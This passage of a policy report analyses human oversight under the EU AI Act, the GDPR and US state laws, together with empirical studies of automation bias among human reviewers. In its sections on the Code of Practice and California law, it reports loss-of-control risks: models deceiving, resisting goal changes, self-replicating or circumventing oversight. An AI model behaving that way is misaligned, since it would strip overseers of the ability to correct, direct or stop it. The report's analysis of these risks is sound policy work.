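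- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim.

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule it, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

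The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement, so software that does this performs more than a procedural task. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case plays too large a part in the decision to count as preparatory. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Sifting job applicants consists largely of such evaluation, so software that does it rarely qualifies for an exception.

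They do help with the tasks around the assessment. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) picks out several hiring examples from the draft, and the table adds the reason for each result.

| Task in recruitment | Status under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding discriminatory wording in a job description | Not high-risk | The task is not among the listed uses |
| Writing a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exception possible | A person has already set the criteria |
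| Working out the qualifications from a rough description of the job | High-risk | The software sets the criteria |
| Extracting data from CVs, or scheduling interviews | Exception possible | The software does not judge the applicant |
| Ranking applicants or scoring their answers | High-risk | The software evaluates people |

The exception is lenient on CV extraction. Software that loses half of an applicant's work history can keep her from getting an interview even though it doesn't evaluate her, yet under the exception no one has to design it for human oversight.

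That exception no longer applies when the extraction tool's output is used to rank candidates. Suppose the parcel company uses three AI agents to fill its supervisor jobs. One extracts data from the CVs, another compares the data with the job requirements, and the third writes invitations and rejections. The Commission would assess all three as a single high-risk system because their joint output influences who gets an interview, even though the provider might argue that extraction and letter-writing are minor tasks. It expressly applies this approach to agents that coordinate through linked actions. Otherwise, a provider could avoid Article 14 by splitting its product into small enough parts.

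The opposite arrangement, in which one agent does several jobs, is harder to classify. An agent might sort job applications and also book van repairs. Its hiring work is clearly a high-risk use, but the Act classifies whole systems, and supervising the van repairs to the same standard seems excessive. A provider would probably try to separate the hiring function, and would have to show that the separation is genuine.

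Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the Commission's guidelines as "draft guidance" on 12 November, and the Omnibus gives the Commission until August 2027 to publish the final version. Recruitment software must comply from December 2027, so its makers may have only four months to adjust to any changes.

### Why a careful reviewer does not change the classification

If the parcel company's recruiter reads every CV in full before she looks at the software's ranking, her rejections fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the software is still high-risk under the AI Act. Human oversight is one of the provider's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission says a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

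A person's role can still be evidence for one of the four exceptions. If a recruiter finishes her assessments and the software then only compares them with earlier hiring rounds, that order helps show that the software detects patterns rather than makes decisions. The provider must still check whether the software profiles people. In the Commission's example, a tool that looks for deviations from past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters who made them stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

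The AI Act's approach is better at preventing evasion. A bank can hire a clerk to confirm its refusals and then argue for years about whether her involvement was meaningful, but such a clerk doesn't help a provider when it classifies a system under Annex III. The drawback is that a company with excellent reviewers starts from the same classification as one with none. Any difference can only come later, when they decide how much oversight is commensurate with the risk.

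### One assistant sold for any use, or with uses excluded

A general-purpose assistant is a hard case for a law based on intended purpose, because it is marketed mainly as useful for many purposes. Suppose a software company sells an assistant that reads documents, drafts text and operates other programs, and the parcel company buys 200 licences.

According to the European Commission, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses will be taken to intend those uses too, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An assistant advertised as "one assistant for every task in your business", with no limits in the contract or manual, is therefore high-risk even before anyone uses it to assess CVs, and the software company that provides it must design it for effective oversight. The law firm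 Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring companies that provide or use chatbots and agents under the rules.

Here, capability comes closest to deciding whether a system is high-risk. An assistant that can read 600 CVs and explain a shortlist could foreseeably be used to select depot supervisors, whereas a spelling checker could not. As assistants improve, more of the uses in Annex III become feasible, so a provider that excludes none of them takes on more obligations.

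The seller of a general-purpose assistant would also struggle to meet these duties. Article 14 requires oversight measures suited to the context of use, but the seller does not know that context. It would have to provide for uses as different as marking exams, assessing asylum claims and approving loans. Most sellers will presumably exclude high-risk uses instead.

The provider of an AI assistant may rule out recruitment, credit scoring and everything else in Annex III in its terms of service, but that clause is not enough if its website still carries a video of an HR manager drawing up a shortlist with the assistant. The Commission expects the limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. Once the provider has removed the video and rewritten the manual, the assistant is no longer high-risk, though its capabilities have not changed. The Commission's test concerns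 how the provider describes and promotes the product, and does not require the assistant to refuse when someone uploads a folder of CVs.

A capable assistant therefore comes under the oversight duty by default, but its provider can exclude it from the duty with consistent wording. The exclusion warns customers, but it shifts the problem to those who ignore the warning.

### When the employer becomes the provider

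A recruiter at the parcel company now connects the assistant to the applications inbox and instructs it to score all 600 applicants and list the best 60. Article 25 addresses this kind of change. An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
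- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The parcel company has done the last of these. From December 2027, it would have the same duties as a maker of recruitment software, including risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, registration and the design duty in Article 14. Data Protection Report notes that compiling the documentation after development is harder than compiling it during development. It may be nearly impossible for a company that did not develop the assistant.

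Under Article 25, the original seller is no longer the provider of this particular system, but it must normally cooperate with the new provider and supply information and reasonable technical access. That obligation does not apply if the seller clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The exclusion therefore spares the seller both the high-risk duties and the duty to hand over documents. The parcel company has a provider's duties but cannot redesign the chat window, so its realistic options are to stop or to buy software made for recruitment.

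An employer that builds its own hiring tool directly on a general-purpose model is somewhat better placed, because the model's maker must give companies that integrate the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

How much an employer must do to change a system's intended purpose is unsettled. Data Protection Report treats using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as sufficient. A reasonable counterargument is that the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's own materials, which the parcel company has not changed, and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for using a product against its instructions. On that reading, a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into the assistant one afternoon has broken the terms of service but has not changed the assistant's intended purpose.

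The broader reading still seems right for the parcel company. Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose systems, and people usually turn these to new purposes by instructing them, without any engineering. If instructions never counted, a company could use such a system to sift 600 applicants with no one responsible for making oversight possible. A standing connection to the inbox and a written instruction look like a new purpose. It is doubtful whether a single afternoon's use would count as one. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify which uses count.

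### Computing power as the trigger for models

The assistant runs on a general-purpose AI model, which the Act regulates regardless of how the parcel company uses it. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the leading models improve.

Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act presumes them once training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications that computers perform. At an illustrative speed of 10^15 useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach that total in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. A developer can usually estimate the figure before training begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that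 it will.

The presumption is rebuttable. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
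- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access

Autonomy matters for both models and systems, but it means something different for each. In Annex XIII it is closer to a capability, because evaluators test how well the model works on its own. In Article 14 it depends heavily on the permissions the deployer has granted. A model that can work alone for a day scores highly on the Annex XIII criterion even if every customer requires it to ask for approval at each step.

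The Commission can change the computing threshold and the criteria by delegated act. That makes this trigger easier to adjust than the eight areas of Annex III, which only the EU's legislators can extend.

Using a model for a new purpose does not make the parcel company responsible for the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on the parcel company's old CVs would use a tiny fraction of that. Few employers could afford the computation needed to become the provider of an advanced model, even though an employer can become the provider of a high-risk system in an afternoon.

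### What the makers of these models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluation: the provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
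- Risk mitigation: it must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model.
- Incident reporting: it must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay.
- Security: it must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

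These duties start earlier than those on high-risk systems because they also cover risks from development. According to a recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to these duties, even if their makers use the models only internally.

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 14 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. So for more than a year, the maker of an advanced model can be fined for testing it badly, while an employer that uses the same model to screen job applicants has no duty under the AI Act to let anyone oversee it.

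The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. If the assistant's seller also trained the model, one authority can see both what the model can do and what the seller says the assistant is for. That should make a merely nominal exclusion easier to spot.

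### The Code of Practice and loss of control

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the Code is the main practical guide. Following the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would.

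The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to analyse four risks in particular. Three involve large-scale misuse or influence: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the chapter defines as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists possible causes such as deception, resistance to having its goals changed, self-replication and autonomous improvement of AI systems.

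That definition is very close to what Article 14 is meant to preserve, since an overseer needs to be able to understand, correct and stop a system. But the Code assigns this work to the model's maker. A signatory defines risk tiers by what a model can do, evaluates whether the model has reached them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. These demands do grow with capability, because a model that reaches a higher tier needs stronger safeguards.

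The chapter does not require a person to oversee the model in each use. It lists the level of human oversight among the circumstances that can affect a model's risk, so a signatory should consider whether customers will run the model unattended. Its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. Signatories must also monitor the model after release. A signatory could meet these requirements with automatic filters and a small team reviewing overall patterns, without making anyone at the parcel company better able to stop the assistant.

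Commitment 8 of the Code uses the word "oversight" for a job done by directors, for example on a board committee that checks how management handles systemic risk. This risk oversight is one of four responsibilities that signatories must allocate within the company, along with risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment, focuses on this allocation as the part most in need of clarification. The commitment also calls for the people who hold these responsibilities to have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. That may lead to better decisions about releasing a model, but it doesn't put anyone in a position to stop an agent while it is running.

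### An advanced agent that no one has to supervise

The same parcel company can run systems that meet one trigger, both or neither. The table shows the AI Act's requirements from December 2027, assuming that none of the company's systems are exempt as older systems.

| What the company runs | Extra duties on the model's maker | Must the system allow a person to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking software on a small specialised model | None | Yes, under Article 14 |
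| An assistant on a model with systemic risk, scoring applicants | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security | Yes, under Article 14 |
| An agent on the same model, negotiating with packaging suppliers day and night | The same four | No |
| A small model that drafts the van-cleaning rota | None | No |

The maker of the packaging agent's model must test whether people can still control the model, and must report serious incidents. But neither the maker nor the parcel company has a duty under Article 14 to ensure that someone can follow the agent's negotiations and stop them, even if the agent has authority to place orders for hundreds of thousands of euros. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either if the agent deals only with companies, because the agent then makes no decisions about individuals.

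The gap is narrower than it appears in the table. The parcel company has its own reasons to watch an agent that spends its money, and the maker may decide after its evaluations to build in approval steps or a stop function for every customer. A model its maker has tested thoroughly may also need less watching. But the maker assesses large-scale risks across all users and does not know the company's suppliers, budget or warehouse space. An agent that orders two years' supply of boxes will not count as a systemic risk.

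### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, California and New York also regulate developers by computing power, but their laws impose no general duty to have a human oversee a system in use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than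 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A large developer's framework must also address the danger that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight mechanisms. Developers must assess these risks, but the law does not require their customers to appoint anyone to oversee a system. A 2025 Illinois bill proposed a yearly outside audit of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, which would also leave the supervision of individual systems to their users.

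## Whether human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch

The laws on advanced models leave most of the work to developers. Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR depend much more on the individual reviewer. They assume that a person overseeing a system will notice and correct its errors. Researchers have tested that assumption, mostly with people who review scores, rankings and predictions.

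A reviewer can fail by missing errors or by overriding correct results. If the recruiter at the parcel company changes ranks at random, she will fix a few mistakes and create many new ones.

### Forty-one policies and the evidence behind them

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for families reported to child services. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

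Green found that policymakers often invoked rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protects either. When they did mention research, they usually expressed doubts, particularly about people relying too heavily on algorithms. No policy he reviewed required anyone to test, before deployment, how well officials worked with the algorithm.

He thinks all of these approaches fail. Officials already make most of the controversial decisions, so a restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover them. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly. Meaningful review is usually said to require authority to disagree, an understanding of the system and attention to all the relevant information. He argues that each of these either makes no difference or is very hard to achieve.

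Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He bases this on his reading of the studies and does not combine them into an average effect. The individual findings are more mixed than the phrase suggests.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias produces omission errors, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the problem. Cockpit alarms are very different from ranked lists of CVs, but the pattern also appears in policing. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they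 were, according to research that Green cites. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Not every override is a mistake, because a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, but the racial gap is much harder to defend.

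*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) calls this opposite tendency algorithm aversion, and suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which tendency will dominate. The paper also provides a good counterexample to Green's pessimism. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help screen reports of child neglect, overrode many of the tool's errors.

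In the studies Green reviews, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions, although Article 14 relies on explanations when it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output. Some explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, participants who could see the inside of a model became worse at detecting its errors.

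Those studies predate today's language models, which can give fluent reasons for almost any answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. That fits the older findings on explanations, but a reviewer can also question a chatbot about its advice, which isn't possible with a bare risk score. An error rate measured in a flight simulator is therefore not a reliable estimate for people reviewing a chatbot's advice.

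### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment similar to the car loan and the depot supervisors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as both job applicants and borrowers. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

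The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told both AI groups what their AI took into account, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

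The warning had no detectable effect on how much the professionals relied on the AI. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI eliminated the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. With the generic AI, they instead discriminated against women, and Italians were also disadvantaged.

The participants did not follow the AI closely, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This helps explain why the Commission's summaries of the project seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either system. Both are accurate, because the AI shifted decisions slightly in the direction of its bias, whatever that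 was, and the reviewers did not filter out the bias when it was harmful.

Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Those who preferred men chose men more often, and this effect was about the same size with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues connect this to earlier work on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that confirms what one already believes. They cite research on street-level bureaucrats, such as police officers, who trusted AI recommendations that matched their professional judgement. In other experiments on selective adherence, participants weighed a prediction of a teacher's performance against evidence that contradicted it. They showed no general automation bias, but they followed predictions of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an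 algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

The Commission's experiment also shows that which system a reviewer should prefer can depend on what counts as an error. The generic hiring model predicted performance with 91.3% accuracy, against 84.5% for the fair one, though the team did not check either figure on a separate test set. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. A reviewer told only to catch wrong predictions would therefore have had good reason to prefer the generic model, although it was discriminatory. Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so the parcel company has to tell its recruiter to look for unfair patterns, which she may not see in any single file.

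Nobody's career depended on the choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Recruiters working under a manager might therefore be worse at resisting a biased tool than the participants were.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data, and a clerk could accept or change it. Around 30% of people got the third profile, for those facing serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that clerks changed the result in just under one case in 100.

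The clerks' circumstances largely explain why they accepted nearly all of the profiling tool's results. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The German research institute HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, so it is hard to interpret the clerks' acceptance as agreement.

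The count of overrides may also miss some of the clerks' influence. Clerks had to match each person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 preset options, and their choice could affect the profile without being registered as an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have reflected what the unemployed person wanted. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system used.

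In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to assess women who report domestic violence. An officer enters the answers to a set of questions, and the resulting score influences what protection the woman gets. Officers may depart from the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, officials told the New York Times, whose investigation The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports the same 95% from a 2014 study. That article also describes officers' power to depart from the score as a power to raise it.

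Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. But *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the system rated about 85% of the women in active cases in November 2024 as facing little risk. If the review and the 85% figure covered the same period, women in the higher bands would have been killed at more than four times the rate of the others, even though they received more protection, so the score does seem to separate women by risk, at least roughly.

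The public figures do not show whether the officers in those 55 cases had evidence that should have led them to raise the score, which is what matters for oversight. Eticas (2024) has tried to examine the system from outside. A summary of such an audit in the AI Incident Database reports that officers raised the score in only 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. Interior ministry sources dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the same sources confirmed that the ministry had refused the auditors access to its databases. The objection to the small sample is reasonable, but it is awkward for the ministry to raise it after refusing access to the larger one.

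Spain's 2025 update to VioGén mostly changed the software and its inputs. VioGén 2 can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her.

### Why a low override rate does not settle the matter

An acceptance rate of 95% or 99%, like the bank clerk's 97%, doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are missing errors. If only one Polish profile in 100 was wrong, clerks who changed one in 100 might have been reviewing them well.

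Suppose a system produces 2,000 yes-or-no results, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Results changed | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Changes 5%, usually for good reasons | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Changes 5% at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Changes 20%, including most of the errors | 400 | 90 | 310 | 320 |

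Of the two reviewers with a 5% override rate, one removes more than half the errors and the other nearly doubles them. The reviewer with the highest override rate does the most damage, despite catching 90 of the 100 errors.

More generally, let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right results she wrongly changes. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If 5% of results are wrong and she corrects 60% of them, she must wrongly change less than about 3.2% of the right ones. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in Spain leaving a woman in danger is far worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe, so an officer there could reasonably raise many scores that did not need raising.

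This is a problem for regulators who treat routine agreement as a warning sign, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office does. The warning is a useful reason to look closer, but it becomes harmful if a company responds by setting a quota of disagreements, because reviewers can meet a quota by changing results at random. Green adds that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides.

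Individual risk scores are also hard to verify. About 14% of women whom VioGén placed at low risk later reported new harm. Because a low score still implies some risk, one woman's later injury does not prove that her score was wrong. An investigator can determine only whether the group suffered more harm than the score implied, and whether the officer ignored specific information about the case.

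To measure what human review adds, researchers need to know how the system and the person would each perform alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses this design at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. It compares the gender balance among candidates the AI recommends, candidates recruiters pick after checking those recommendations, and candidates recruiters find by searching manually. Recruiters choose whether to look at the recommendations, so those who look may differ from those who don't. A company could get a cleaner result by assigning cases at random.

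### What helps reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the output is one of the more promising changes. Green cites experiments in which a preliminary human decision improved how people and algorithms worked together, but he gives no effect size. Deciding first also takes a lot of time. If the parcel company's recruiter spends five minutes forming her own view of each of 600 applicants, she needs 50 hours, and the software has saved her very little time. The company could ask her to do this for a random sample of applicants and use the results to estimate what she misses in the rest.

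Giving reviewers more time should help too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and the reports from Polish clerks and Spanish police suggest the same. None of these sources measures how much an extra minute per case helps.

*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people examine their decisions more thoroughly when they expect to answer for them, and suggests that direct contact with those affected might have the same effect. The effect depends on which decisions they must answer for. The Polish clerks had to worry about changing a profile but hardly at all about accepting a bad one, so accountability made them more passive. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. It could discourage careless changes, but it also makes accepting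 the algorithm's recommendation easier than overriding it. A fairer arrangement would also require brief reasons for a sample of acceptances.

Reviewers cannot correct anything without the authority to disagree, but the American judges had full authority and often used it badly. Training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and studies found the bias even after explicit instructions to check the system.

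The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right and for guidance on when to override the system. Guidance is easy to give, but feedback is harder because it is available for only some decisions. A bank learns which borrowers failed to repay, but never whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a clerk who wrongly confirms refusals may go for years without finding out.

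The forced-error tests that Spain's AI agency recommends avoid this problem, because whoever plants the errors knows the right answers. The tests need enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If the recruiter catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If she catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. The test should also include correct results, to count how many she wrongly changes.

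The World Economic Forum article goes further and proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to practice regularly doing the work unaided, as pilots do. This seems a sensible requirement for the role, and it would give inspectors something to check besides the overseer's job title.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

More fundamentally, Green argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a bad tool acceptable. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the score's accuracy and relied on judges' discretion to compensate. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is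 contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Responsibility also shifts down the hierarchy. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the police officers, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. The people who had bought the system and decided how to use it could describe the episode as a bad investigation.

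Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a public agency would have to justify in writing that the tool belongs in that decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and he would include police face recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

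- If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can mostly automate it.
- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should also decide without it unless research shows that it improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to show by experiment that people and the algorithm can work together. Developers would start with lab studies of members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then test practitioners. The agency would keep monitoring after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. It would also have to publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the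 council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This proposal's strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the tool. The AI Act does not expressly require a trial showing that overseers catch errors, though the automation-bias tests in the draft European standard may come close to such a trial.

The burden of proof is one-sided, though. Agencies must justify using an algorithm but not leaving decisions to officials, even though Green accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He replies that agencies that reject an algorithm can still pursue other reforms, which is true but doesn't oblige them to. A fairer rule would require agencies to measure officials' current error rate first and then show that the new arrangement has a lower one. Lab results may also not hold in practice. Polish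 job centres used the same tool in very different ways depending on local habits, so monitoring after adoption probably deserves more weight than the experiments before it.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, shares Green's doubts about individual overseers but proposes a remedy borrowed from democratic theory, which is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers, like public officials, may be incompetent or badly motivated. He also distinguishes people who contribute to a decision from people who correct it afterwards, and argues that the two roles need different improvements. A clerk who approves loans might benefit from deciding before she sees the score, while someone who monitors refusals already sent needs good alerts and the power to reverse them.

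### What accuracy studies leave out

Defenders of oversight can reply that it was never meant only to catch errors. *Better together* notes that legal writing also connects human oversight with personal autonomy, procedural safeguards and liability. Suppose the woman who was refused a car loan speaks to a reviewer, who hears her out, explains the refusal and confirms it. In an accuracy study, the reviewer would count as having added nothing, even though she now has an explanation and knows who upheld the refusal.

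The experiments may also understate how well such a review corrects errors. In the Commission's study, the researchers deliberately gave the models only the information that the professionals could see. This kept the comparison clean, but it meant that reviewers had no information the AI lacked. An applicant who contests a decision can bring facts that the system never had. The professionals thought their value lay in judging an applicant's specific situation, but the experiment cannot show whether they were right.

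This reply is strongest for the GDPR's right to a human reviewer after a refusal, because the applicant starts the review and supplies the facts. Even then, as Green objects, many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. Under the Polish scheme, unemployed people could neither challenge their profile nor demand human intervention.

This argument is a weaker defence of an overseer who watches a system from inside the company. The applicants she is meant to protect may never know she exists, so they have no chance to put their case to her. Accountability needs someone with power over the outcome, and the Detroit detective had not chosen the software. Article 14 is also meant to reduce risks, and naming a responsible person does not do that by itself. If a recruiter notices one bad ranking in ten, her employer can name the person responsible for the other nine, but those applicants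 still did not get an interview.

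## How rising capability changes what an overseer can do

The reviewers in the studies so far mostly judged one score, ranking or match at a time. An AI agent can give its overseer several hours' worth of work to review at once, and some of it may already have taken effect. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. Three become harder to meet as systems improve: knowing enough, being able to change the outcome, and staying attentive. The fourth, the overseer's intentions, depends less on how good the system is, although an employer that bought an agent to save time may not want the overseer to slow it down.

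### More work than one person can check

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take nearly five hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put a preview of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, at 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer, so the true figure could be much higher.

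Suppose that checking work properly takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do it. (The fraction is invented.) In a 7.5-hour day, one overseer could check six tasks that would each take a person five hours, but fewer than two that would take 16. If an AI agent finishes each task in under an hour, she has to hold it back to her own pace, leave most of its work unchecked, or get help. In practice, checking time varies enormously with the type of work. A program that has to pass a set of tests is much quicker to check, but a market report in which she must trace every claim to its source could take nearly as long to check as to write.

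Actual use lags well behind these test results. A typical turn of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, lasts about 45 seconds from the user's instruction to the agent's next stop. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The growth did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes part of it to users gradually trusting the agent with more. Autonomy can therefore keep rising for some time even if models stop improving.

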